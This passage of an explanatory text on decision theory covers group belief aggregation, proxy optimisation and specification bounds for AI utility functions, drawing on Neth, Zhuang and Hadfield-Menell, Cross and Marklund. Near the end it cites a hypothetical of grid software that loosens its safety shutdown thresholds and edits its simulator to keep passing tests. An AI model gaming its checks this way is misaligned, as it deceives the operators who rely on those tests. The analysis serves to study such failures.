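The man with the bad back did not have this problem because both explanations fitted all of his bets, whereas the designer of the farm tool fitted the prior to a single act. We could catch the mistake before the test by asking the farmer what she would plant after each possible result. If she would plant carrots either way, the prior was compensating for a value that the utility function leaves out.

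### Two men who both want a duel

A tool that advises several people also has to deal with their different beliefs. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can back out. For each man, winning has utility 1, losing (and dying) has utility −5, and calling off the duel has utility 0, so he wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Suppose each is 90% sure he will win.

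| | First man wins | Second man wins | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | −5 | 0.4 by his own prior |
| Second man | −5 | 1 | 0.4 by his own prior |
| Both, with equal weights | −4 | −4 | −4 under any shared prior |

Both men want the duel, but their utilities sum to −4 whoever wins. A maximiser that weights the men equally and uses a single prior will therefore call it off, whatever that prior is. Even under the first man's prior, the duel beats no duel only if his utility gets more than eleven times the weight of the other man's.

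The trouble comes from the difference in beliefs. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result about groups whose members agree on all the probabilities. If the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members'.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, showed what happens when beliefs differ. They wanted a general procedure that meets four conditions:

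- The group's prior depends only on the members' priors.
- The group's utility function depends only on the members' utility functions.
- If all the members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never chooses an option when every member would prefer another.

They proved that under any such procedure, the group's prior is always that of one particular member. Mongin later found a similar impossibility result in Savage's framework.

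The most popular reply gives up the fourth condition. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that agreement about what to do has no moral force if people agree for conflicting reasons. He assumes that everyone is ideally reflective and can defend their preferences, so the duellists may both have considered preferences in the full sense. The mistake is to count them as agreeing, since each man wants the duel because he thinks the other will die, and at most one of them can be right.

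Gilboa and colleagues propose a weaker condition. If the members agree on the probabilities of every outcome of two options and are all indifferent between them, the group should be indifferent too. They prove that, under Savage-style assumptions, the condition holds exactly when the group's prior is a weighted sum of the members' priors and its utility function is a weighted sum of their utility functions. With equal weights, the duellists' group gives each man an even chance of winning and calls off the duel. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and without further conditions one person could get all the weight. The weights for beliefs can also differ from those for values, which makes sense if one member knows more about the facts.

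In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a different test, which counts a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. The duel fails, because the two men can't both have more than a 5/6 chance of winning. Swapping an apple for an orange passes, because the two people differ only in their tastes, which can't be mistaken.

Averaging beliefs also has a weakness. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the weaker condition can override what everyone would prefer if they shared their information. Suppose a ship is in harbour A, B or C. Ann has learned that it isn't in A and thinks B and C equally likely. Bob has learned that it isn't in B and thinks A and C equally likely. Both would rather have a prize worth 6 for certain than a prize worth 10 if the ship is in C, because each gives C a probability of 1/2. The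 average of their priors also gives C a probability of 1/2, so the group takes the 6. But if Ann and Bob shared what they had learned, they would know that the ship is in C, and both would prefer the 10. So a tool should ask people what they know and let them revise their beliefs before it averages them.

We can also keep every unanimous preference by calculating each man's expected utility from his own prior and adding the results. The duel then scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and goes ahead. The sum is still an expected utility, but its utility function depends on the state. With a shared prior of 1/2, each man's utility gets a weight of 1.8 if he wins and 0.2 if he dies. This method avoids Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem because the group's values now depend on the members' beliefs. But it's hard to see why a man's utility should get a ninth of the weight if he turns out to be wrong about surviving.

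All of these replies require us to know what the members believe, and we may not be able to infer this from their choices. Suppose two other gentlemen also want a duel, but each thinks his chance of winning is 1/2 and assigns a utility of 6 to winning and −5 to losing. They share a belief, their utilities sum to 1 whoever wins, and every method described here would allow the duel. An observer who sees only that both men prefer the duel can't tell which pair they are, so somebody has to ask them who they think will win.

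## Writing a simpler utility function and maximising it

A designer who has settled on a prior still has to write a utility function, and may not be able to write a complete one. The usual shortcut is to count a few things that are easy to measure. Schools judge teaching by test scores, governments judge welfare by GDP, and universities judge research by citations. Each number is related to what people want, but none covers all of it.

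A *proxy* is a function that someone maximises in place of the one they care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse. He starts from a mathematical model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* to study machines whose instructions leave out some of what their designers value.

### Features, lower bounds and costs

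The model describes the world by *n* numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as how much happiness or beauty there is. A full list of these numbers is a *state*. These states are what earlier sections called outcomes, because the maximiser brings them about. They are different from Savage's states, which the chooser can't control. The model has no uncertainty and therefore no prior.

Each feature *i* has a lower bound $b_i$, the least of it there can be. Resources are limited too. A cost function *c* gives every state a number, and the maximiser can afford a state only if that number is at most zero. The possible states are therefore

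$$S=\{s:\ c(s)\le 0\ \text{ and }\ s_i\ge b_i\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

The *true utility* function *u* depends on all *n* features and ranks states as the person would on reflection. The *proxy utility* function *û* depends on only some of them, the *mentioned features*, and the rest are the *unmentioned features*. The cost function and both utility functions are continuous. Raising any feature raises the cost and the true utility, and raising a mentioned feature also raises the proxy.

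These assumptions are enough to prove that **if a possible state maximises the proxy, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound in that state.**

Suppose this were false, so that some state *s* maximises the proxy while an unmentioned feature *k* is above its lower bound. Lower *k* by an amount ε small enough to keep it above the bound. The proxy ignores *k*, so its value stays the same, but the new state costs less, so its cost is now below zero. Because the cost function is continuous, we can raise some mentioned feature *j* by a small amount δ and still afford the result. This gives the state

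$$s'=s-\varepsilon e_k+\delta e_j,$$

where $e_k$ and $e_j$ stand for one unit of each feature. The proxy is higher in *s′* than in *s*, so *s* didn't maximise it after all.

The same holds for a machine that improves the world step by step. If its proxy score approaches the highest possible value and the world settles into some state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state.

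The proof does not depend on the true utility function, so it also covers someone who cares only about one feature but maximises a second feature because the two have usually occurred together. If the two compete for resources, maximising the second drives the first to its minimum, however closely they were correlated before.

### An example with happiness and beauty

Neth's example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below 0, true utility is *x* + *y*, and the maximiser can afford any state with

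$$2^x+2^y\le 20.$$

Each extra point of a feature takes twice as many resources as the last, so the best plan is to divide resources equally between the two features. Then $2^x=2^y=10$, so each feature is about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64.

Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the designer uses happiness alone as the proxy. Beauty then falls to 0, where it still uses up $2^0=1$ of the 20. That leaves 19 for happiness, which rises to about 4.25. True utility is also 4.25. Here is one route the maximiser might take from a world with 3 of each:

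| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, the proxy and true utility rise together. After the second row, the maximiser can raise the proxy only by reducing beauty. When happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, the resources that would produce a little more happiness would produce about four times as much beauty, but the maximiser uses them for happiness. From that point to the last row, happiness rises by 0.25 and true utility falls by 1.75.

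If the world starts with 2 of each, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. The maximiser still removes all the beauty, but the world ends up slightly better. So the theorem alone doesn't show that maximising a proxy does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a state with every unmentioned feature at its minimum may even be optimal. Showing harm requires a further condition, and the two papers propose different ones.

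### Compactness

A set of states is *compact* if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch out forever in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, which Neth calls **Compactness**, is that for every level of utility *v*, the feasible states with true utility of at least *v* form a compact set. This condition doesn't involve the lower bounds. Roughly, it means that if we keep changing the world in any one direction, the world must eventually become infeasible or its true utility must fall below *v*.

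The happiness and beauty example satisfies the condition. Happiness can't exceed 4.32, because $2^{4.32}$ is about 20. If total utility must be at least *v*, beauty can't fall below *v* − 4.32, and the same limits apply with the two features swapped.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when Compactness holds, maximising any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any level *v*, provided that a feature the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. Compactness guarantees that one of the states with true utility of at least *v* has the highest proxy score among them. If the omitted feature can still fall from there, we can trade a little of it for a feature the proxy includes and get a higher proxy score. The new state must have true utility below *v*, because no state with true utility of at least *v* scores that high. A maximiser that keeps raising the proxy score will eventually pass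 the highest score among those states, and true utility will then stay below *v*.

For example, if beauty can fall as low as −10, maximising happiness leads to about 4.32 happiness and −10 beauty, a true utility of −5.68. The maximiser destroys ten more points of beauty to gain 0.07 points of happiness. Even a world that started with 2 of each ends up much worse off.

Compactness fails if giving up some of one feature to get more of the other always raises true utility. Suppose the maximiser can reach any state with *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and true utility is *x* + 2*y*. Giving up a point of *x* always allows another point of *y*, which is worth twice as much. The maximiser therefore reaches the best possible state by maximising a proxy that counts only *y*, although *x* matters too.

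Neth has two objections to Compactness as an account of when proxies fail. The first is that Compactness is too weak to show that a proxy does harm in the actual world. The theorem guarantees harm only if some lower bound is low enough, and the actual bound may not be. In the original example, beauty can't fall below 0, so the world that starts with 2 of each ends up better even though Compactness holds.

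The second objection is that the condition is also too strong, because it rules out every true utility function with a lower limit. If no state can be worse than some level *m*, then every affordable state has utility of at least *m*. The affordable states stretch out forever, because lowering a feature always makes a state cheaper, so they don't form a compact set. Yet a lower limit on utility needn't protect anyone from a bad proxy. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with

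$$\sigma(x+y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks the states exactly as *x* + *y* does, so the best state is still 3.32 of each and the proxy still leads to the corner with no beauty. Nothing about the failure has changed, but Compactness no longer holds.

This objection carries more weight after the devil's tickets and Savage's postulates, which both gave us reasons to want bounded utility.

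Compactness also depends on the utilities of states that can never occur. It ignores the lower bounds, so whether it holds depends on how bad it would be for beauty to be −10, even when beauty can't go below 0. We could make the condition true or false by changing only the utilities of these impossible states, which wouldn't affect anything the maximiser does.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

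Neth proposes two other conditions, which concern only possible states. **Minimal Balance** holds if every possible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy puts all the unmentioned features at their minimum, so it can't lead to any of these states.

This condition seems likely to hold for most proxies people use, because the first small amount of a good thing is often worth much more than a little extra of something we already have in abundance. It is also easier to meet the more features a proxy leaves out, since only one of them has to be worth some resources.

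A proxy that leaves out something that matters doesn't always do harm, though. In an example from Neth, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy counts only *y*, and the limit on resources is $2^{x+3}+2^y\le 20$. The best state has no *x* and about 3.58 of *y*, for a utility of 7.17. Raising *x* to 1 would leave only enough resources for 2 of *y*, and utility would fall to 5. Maximising the proxy also leads to the best state, because *x* uses too many resources to be worth producing.

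Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over shared resources. The unmentioned features are like people with nobody to speak for them, and a good bargain wouldn't leave all of them with nothing. The comparison helps if the features are the well-being of different people. It is weaker for beauty or convenience, which there is no reason to provide if doing so means giving up something more valuable.

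A tool that misses the best state may still be worth using if it improves on what we have. The condition **Actual Balance** therefore uses the present as its baseline. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and every possible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave us worse off than we are now.

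Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. The best possible state is at least as good as the present state, which is better than any state with a given feature at its minimum. So that feature must be above its minimum in the best state too.

In the example, the best anyone can do without beauty is 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds in a world that starts with 3 of each and fails in one that starts with 2. In general, the better things are now, the more we risk by maximising a proxy. A country in famine might be right to maximise food production and ignore everything else for a while, but a comfortable country would probably regret it.

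Neth illustrates the condition with a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its research improves at first, but later its members publish many variations on the same paper. The department might accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but no number of papers would compensate if none had any significance.

This is a convincing case because significance is essential to research. Actual Balance is much harder to establish for features that are merely nice to have, because losing just one of them would have to outweigh every improvement the freed resources could make possible.

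The same result follows from a weaker condition, that the present is better than every possible state in which all the unmentioned features are at their minimum. This is enough because maximising the proxy puts them all at their minimum together. Suppose a town would happily close either its swimming pool or its library to pay for better roads, but would hate to lose both. Actual Balance fails, because the town could lose either one and still be better off. But a planner who maximises the quality of the roads will close both.

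### How much a proxy costs

Finding out what really matters takes time and money, so a slightly harmful proxy might still be the sensible choice. Neth defines two measures of what we lose. Let $s^*$ be the state that maximises the proxy and $s_0$ the state we start from. Then

$$\ell_1=\max_{s\in S}u(s)-u(s^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell_2=u(s_0)-u(s^*).$$

*Ideal proxy loss*, $\ell_1$, is how much worse the result is than the best we could have done. *Actual proxy loss*, $\ell_2$, is how much worse it is than leaving things alone. Minimal Balance makes $\ell_1$ positive, and Actual Balance makes $\ell_2$ positive.

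| Start | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 happiness, 3 beauty | 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40 | 6 − 4.25 = 1.75 |
| 2 happiness, 2 beauty | 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40 | 4 − 4.25 = −0.25 |

The 2.40 comes from the unrounded figures. Finding and maximising the true utility function is worth doing if the effort uses up less than 2.40 units of utility. But we can't calculate the 2.40 without the true utility function, so we have to guess beforehand whether the search will be worthwhile.

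The size of the loss also depends on more than the ranking of states. The utility functions *x* + *y* and σ(*x* + *y*) rank all the states in the same order. But under the first, having 4.25 happiness and no beauty for certain is as good as a gamble with a 64% chance of the best state and a 36% chance of having nothing. Under the second, it is as good as a gamble with a 97% chance of the best state and a 3% chance of having nothing. So someone with the first function should take considerable trouble to avoid the proxy, while someone with the second might reasonably not bother.

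The two balance conditions don't depend on these numbers. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only judgements about which states are better than others. Neth points out that these judgements can have gaps. Someone who can't rank the army against the church can still be sure that both are better than a life without friends, and can object to a tool that ignores friendship.

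### How long the harm takes

Neth's results describe where the maximiser ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. On the route in the table, happiness reaches 4 before true utility drops back to its starting level of 6. By then the maximiser has made about 80% of its possible progress on the proxy. If it always runs out of time or computing power before that point, maximising the proxy does more good than harm.

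But the model doesn't guarantee that true utility will rise at first. The maximiser might start by raising happiness from 3 to 3.01 and removing all the beauty in the same step. This would raise the proxy but lower true utility from 6 to 3.01.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more encouraging result in a different model. For any amount of information about what the designer wants, however small, some proxy containing that much does better than acting in ignorance, as long as the agent maximises it only weakly. They assume that some of the policies that look equally good in ignorance are in fact better than others. The designer still has to find a good proxy, because the result doesn't show that every proxy is safe to maximise weakly.

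The distinction between the short run and the long run applies to machines that improve things gradually. An expected-utility maximiser immediately picks the best option on its menu. If the menu contains every possible state, it picks the last row of the table. If the menu is short, the theorem may not apply. For example, if the only options are a state with 3 happiness and 3 beauty and a state with 3.3 happiness and 3.2 beauty, a machine that counts only happiness picks the second, and so would we. A crude utility function may therefore work well for years and then fail when someone gives the machine more options.

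Neth thinks proxy failure is especially relevant to AI because developers use a lot of computing power to optimise their systems for a proxy, and because one system may affect very many people.

### When the unmentioned feature helps

The proof assumes that lowering any feature frees up resources, so lowering one that the utility function leaves out allows more of one it includes. This is often true in real life, but not always. Suppose a farmer wants to maximise the harvest over the next fifty years and doesn't care about the health of the soil for its own sake. The farmer still looks after the soil, because ruining it would make large harvests harder. The model excludes cases like this. A farmer who counts only this year's harvest may well exhaust the soil, because over a single year a large harvest and healthy soil do compete.

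Long before the work on AI, economists recognised that competition between goals matters. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus in such cases, even when the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

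Holmstrom's later lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), gives the example of an employee who sells goods and also affects the firm's reputation. The firm can easily count sales, but reputation is hard to measure. If working on one task doesn't make the other harder, the firm can pay a commission equal to the full value of each sale without harming its reputation. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, the firm should pay a lower commission. So leaving something out of what we reward does harm when that thing competes with what we do reward.

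A fixed wage makes sense for people, who often do some good work without a bonus. The idea is harder to apply to a maximiser, which has no goals beyond its utility function. The closest equivalent would be to give every outcome the same utility, and then the maximiser would have no reason to prefer good teaching to none.

The model leaves out another kind of failure, in which a score rises without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test. This raised their scores without teaching them even the basic skills being tested. In the happiness example, by contrast, the maximiser does produce more happiness.

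### Too complex to write or too simple to trust

Neth concludes that anyone who wants to apply decision theory faces a dilemma. A *broad* utility function includes everything that matters, but is too complicated to write down and use. A *narrow* one, such as a function of money alone, is easy to write down, but maximising it eventually leads to results we would reject. Neth applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Both rely on measures that are best understood as proxies, so maximising those measures may be self-defeating in the long run.

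How strong is the claim that a broad function is too complicated? Marklund and colleagues try to put a number on it. They consider a very capable agent that knows how the world works and maximises whatever function the designer gives it. They then ask how many bits of information about the true utility function the designer must supply to get an average result of at least *v*. Under their assumptions,

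$$\text{bits}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right).$$

Here *q* is slightly more than the average result of maximising a function that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. *p* is the probability that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to bring about the easiest outcome. The bound grows as *p* shrinks because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it. The designer therefore has to supply a long list of alternatives, roughly 1/*p* of them.

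Suppose *v* is 0.5, *q* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be vastly higher. In their main example, an outcome is the entire future record of a company's software. Describing one record might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of records.

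The calculation assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups with the same value, but one group's value still can't be inferred from another's. Human values seem more orderly. Someone who dislikes power cuts on Monday probably dislikes them on Tuesday too. A formula can also be much shorter than a list: *x* + *y* is three characters long and ranks infinitely many states. Nobody has found a formula for everything a person cares about, so the first half of the dilemma is a real difficulty, but this theorem doesn't prove that no such formula exists.

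Many functions also fall between these two kinds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends content and has four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The results below assume that none of the four can fall below zero.

| Goals the proxy counts | Level of each counted goal | Level of each ignored goal | True utility |
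|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | none ignored | 20 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Maximising any incomplete proxy will lower the true utility of a site that starts at 18, but a site that starts at 12 will gain if the proxy counts at least two of the goals. So adding one more goal to the function can be well worth the effort, even if the function is still incomplete. Cross and colleagues have modelled a different problem, in which the proxy counts every goal but weighs them wrongly.

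A utility function can include features that nobody can measure precisely, although Neth's argument for leaving features out relies on how hard they are to measure. An expected-utility maximiser only needs a probability for each possible level of a feature. Suppose a tool's utility function adds happiness and beauty, and the tool must choose between 4.25 happiness with no beauty and 3.32 happiness with an unknown amount of beauty, to which it assigns equal probabilities of being 1 or 5. The second option has an expected utility of 3.32 + 3 = 6.32, so the tool picks it. A rough guess protects beauty far better than ignoring it would. The guess may be badly wrong, in which case the problem is the tool's prior.

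### What a failing proxy can and can't refute

In the model, a proxy does harm when it lowers true utility. This presupposes that a true utility function exists and that maximising it would give the right result. In the example, maximising *x* + *y* gives 3.32 of each, which is exactly what the person wants. A utility function can therefore fit a person's preferences even when a proxy for it fails, so the proxy's failure doesn't show that no utility function fits.

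Even if many utility functions fail to match what people prefer on reflection, another may succeed. Infinitely many functions increase only with happiness or only with beauty, and all of them fail here, while *x* + *y* succeeds. Ruling out every function at once requires a conflict like Allais's.

The model also gives us no evidence that a fitting utility function exists. Its true utility function only has to rank states that are certain, while an expected-utility maximiser also has to rank gambles correctly. Rhoda, who gives less weight to improvements she isn't sure to get, can rank states that are certain, and a bad proxy would harm her too, but we have seen that expected utility can't match her choices between gambles.

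Neth sketches a way to include uncertainty in the model by letting each number stand for the *expected* amount of a feature, or for an amount weighted for risk in something like Rhoda's way. The theorem still holds, but the model then leaves out some things people care about. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 10 each or nothing each, and another gives 10 to one of them and nothing to the other. Both tosses give each person an expected 5, so the model must treat the tosses as equally good, but someone who cares about equality may prefer the first.

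Neth's dilemma matters most for the specification question, but the theorem doesn't settle that question either. It shows what happens if the designer leaves something out of the utility function. Whether the designer has to do so depends on how complicated people's values are and how well we can estimate the features that are hard to measure. In the two-feature example, anyone can write down the true utility function.

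In the model, maximising a proxy far enough gives a result the person would reject if the proxy leaves out a feature, that feature competes with the ones the proxy counts, and losing it would make things worse than they are now. This applies to a large class of functions. The maximiser can still satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. For example, a machine that maximises only happiness has complete, transitive and consistent preferences, but it will give up all the beauty in the world to gain the last quarter of a point of happiness.

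## How close a utility function must be to the right one

A utility function can include everything that matters and still give some outcomes the wrong number. Even a few wrong numbers can be harmful, because the maximiser picks the outcome with the highest number, and that number may be highest only because it is wrong. If the maximiser picked outcomes at random, a few errors would do little harm, since most outcomes would have the right number.

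### One wrong number out of four

Cross and colleagues give the example of two trains approaching a junction. Software sets two switches, and each train either goes straight or turns. Turning slows a train, and if both turn, they crash.

| Result | True utility | Proxy utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
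| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is exactly right about three of the four results, but a maximiser using it will crash the trains. If its one mistake had been to give the second result 0.8 instead of 0.7, the maximiser would have chosen correctly. The share of correct numbers is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which depends on which number is wrong and by how much.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy *catastrophic* if optimising it ever more strongly drives true utility to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and the method. They then ask how strict a test has to be to exclude such proxies. Suppose there are *N* outcomes with utilities between 0 and 1, and the test allows the proxy to be wrong about a share β of them. If no outcome has a true utility of 1, and the outcomes are not all equally good, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when

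$$\beta\ge\frac1N.$$

We build one by copying the true function and changing the worst outcome's utility to 1. If β is below 1/*N*, the test allows no mistakes, so only the true function passes.

A junction with twenty switches has just over a million possible settings. A utility function that matches the right one on 99.9999% of them can still have one wrong number, which can be enough to make a maximiser choose the wrong setting. Someone who checked 10,000 settings at random would have a 99% chance of missing the error.

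A proxy must be wrong about more outcomes to be catastrophic if some outcomes are perfect, with a true utility of 1. It must rate every perfect outcome below 1 and give a worst outcome the highest utility. With *k* perfect outcomes, that takes at least *k* + 1 mistakes, provided that the true function takes at least three different values. If half the switch settings were perfect, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about more than half of all settings. This holds only if the proxy's utilities also have an upper limit of 1. If it could give the crash a utility of 2, one mistake would again be enough.

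A limit on the size of the errors is much more useful than a limit on how many there are. Suppose the proxy *û* is never off by more than ε for any outcome. Let *x* be the outcome that maximises the proxy and *y* the outcome that is really best. Then

$$u(x)\ \ge\ \hat u(x)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat u(y)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ u(y)-2\varepsilon.$$

If no outcome's utility is off by more than 0.05, the maximiser's choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best option. The same holds for gambles if the prior is right, because the average of errors of at most 0.05 is also at most 0.05. But checking a random sample of outcomes shows only how common errors are, not how large the largest one is.

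### A spike too thin to find

Cross and colleagues show that a catastrophic proxy can pass testing even when outcomes vary continuously, although a continuous function can't be wrong at a single point and right everywhere else. In their model, each outcome is a point with *n* coordinates between 0 and 1, which could record the positions of atoms in a box. Both utility functions are continuous, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A tester samples points from some probability density and accepts the proxy if the chance of an error larger than α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes.

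The proof adds a thin spike to the true utility function at its worst point. Suppose true utility equals a single coordinate *x*, which runs from 0 to 1, so the worst outcome is at 0. The proxy starts at 1 when *x* is 0 and drops to 0 by the time *x* is 0.001. It rejoins the true function at 0.002, follows it up to 0.99 and stays level from there. This proxy is off by more than 0.01 on less than a thousandth of the line. But it reaches its maximum only at *x* = 0, so a maximiser will choose the worst outcome.

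Requiring the proxy to change gradually would help in this example. If it can't change by more than 10 per unit of distance, a spike of height 1 must extend about 0.1 from its peak, so random tests would soon hit it. With twenty coordinates, however, a spike that wide fits into a cube with sides of 0.2, which takes up about one part in 10¹⁴ of the space, so random tests would practically never find it.

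These theorems prove that harmful proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy in their proof as not particularly natural. In the railway example, someone might learn from the first three results that the value drops by 0.2 when the second train turns and by 0.5 when the first does. Subtracting both gives the crash 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which is still the lowest number in the table, even though nobody has mentioned crashes. To work out how likely a catastrophic proxy is, we would need to know which functions training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but what counts as simple depends on the programming language, as it does with universal priors.

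The theorems are a good reason not to treat a high score on a random test as proof of safety, but they don't give us reason to expect that most functions that pass will lead to disaster.

### The right features at the wrong exchange rate

A utility function without strange spikes can also contain large errors. A designer can include every feature that matters, make utility rise with each of them, and still get the trade-offs between them wrong. Cross and colleagues imagine software that runs a restaurant, with a utility function based on the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but make customers less satisfied.

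Call a combination of features *efficient* if no possible combination has more of one feature without having less of another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the possible combinations are bounded, the following two statements are equivalent for any level *v* below the best possible true utility:

- Some proxy that rises with every feature leads to a true utility of *v* or less.
- Some efficient combination (or limit of possible combinations) has a true utility of *v* or less.

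Serving as many meals as possible to completely dissatisfied customers is efficient, because nobody could serve more meals. Some proxy that values both meals and satisfaction therefore leads to this outcome.

This result is also about what can happen, and it allows any exchange rate, however absurd. The earlier example of happiness and beauty shows how wrong the rate has to be. True utility there is the sum of the two, and $2^x+2^y$ can't exceed 20. Suppose the proxy gives happiness too much weight.

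| Weight of happiness relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight of happiness reduces true utility by less than 3%. The maximiser gives up all the beauty only when the weight is nineteen times too high, and the result is then the same as if the proxy had ignored beauty. In this example, a rough guess at the right weight is far better than leaving beauty out.

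Including every feature also usually rules out the worst possible result. The restaurant software will never choose to serve no meals and leave customers unhappy, because increasing either feature would raise its score. A proxy of this kind can lead to the worst possible state only if that state has more of some feature than every other possible state. Cross and colleagues admit that this situation isn't very natural.

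### How much a designer has to specify

In the last section's example, Marklund and colleagues' lower bound on the information in a safe utility function came to about 2.3 million bits. A toy case from their paper shows where the bound's two factors come from.

Suppose there is an endless list of outcomes, and each has a 1% chance of being safe. Safe outcomes have utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. A capable agent can bring about only one outcome in a million, and the designer doesn't know which ones. The designer writes a utility function before the agent finds out which outcomes it can reach. The agent then picks the one with the highest value under that function. The designer wants the result to be safe at least half the time.

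Imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, with only one group within the agent's reach. In each group, the agent would pick the outcome to which the designer has given the highest number. If the designer knows nothing about the outcomes, this one has a 1% chance of being safe. Information theory gives the least information that can raise the chance to 50%:

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.82-0.49=2.33\ \text{bits}.$$

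This is the first factor, and the number of groups, one million, is the second. We multiply them to get the 2.3 million bits because the designer can't tell which group the agent will be able to reach and can't learn about one group from another. Making the choice certain to be safe in 500,000 groups and ignoring the rest would take more, 3.3 million bits.

The second factor matters far more. If safe outcomes were ten thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the first factor would rise only from 2.3 to 9.0 bits. If outcomes were a thousand times harder to reach, the designer would need a thousand times as much information.

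A 50% chance of safety matters as a goal because Marklund and colleagues assume that an agent acting at random is safe more often than that. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which harms nobody, but a very capable robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. In their model, the danger comes from combining great competence with too little information about what people want.

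### When one outcome's value predicts another's

The result depends heavily on assuming that the values of different outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that an outcome is safe exactly when it meets seven yes-or-no conditions, and that each condition holds in half of all outcomes, independently of the others. Then one outcome in 128, or about 0.8%, is safe, close to the toy case. But if the designer and the agent share a list of 1,000 possible conditions, the designer can specify the right seven, and the right answer to each, in about 64 bits. The agent can apply them to any outcome it can reach, including ones the designer never thought of.

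Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value. The calculation then uses the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a group, rather than one particular outcome. They argue that this may not help much. If the agent can't reach one outcome, it probably can't reach similar ones in the same group either, so the second factor stays at a million.

That seems right for narrow groups, such as software logs that differ in a few lines. It's much less plausible for a broad group like "the power stays on all year", since an agent could bring that about in many ways, and at least one will usually be possible. If the agent can reach each group half the time, the second factor falls from a million to two, and the bound falls to less than five bits.

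The bound is therefore alarming only if bad outcomes come in a great many unrelated kinds. Marklund and colleagues give a reason to think they might. In one of their examples, software that manages an energy grid gets a higher score for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then changes the simulator so it still passes. A designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but listing every such trick in advance is much harder. This is a good argument that seven conditions won't be enough, but it doesn't show that we would need millions of independent ones.

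### When rare errors outweigh common ones

The size of the largest errors also determines what happens as we use a proxy to choose from more options. Suppose software writes several answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true quality of the answers follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1.

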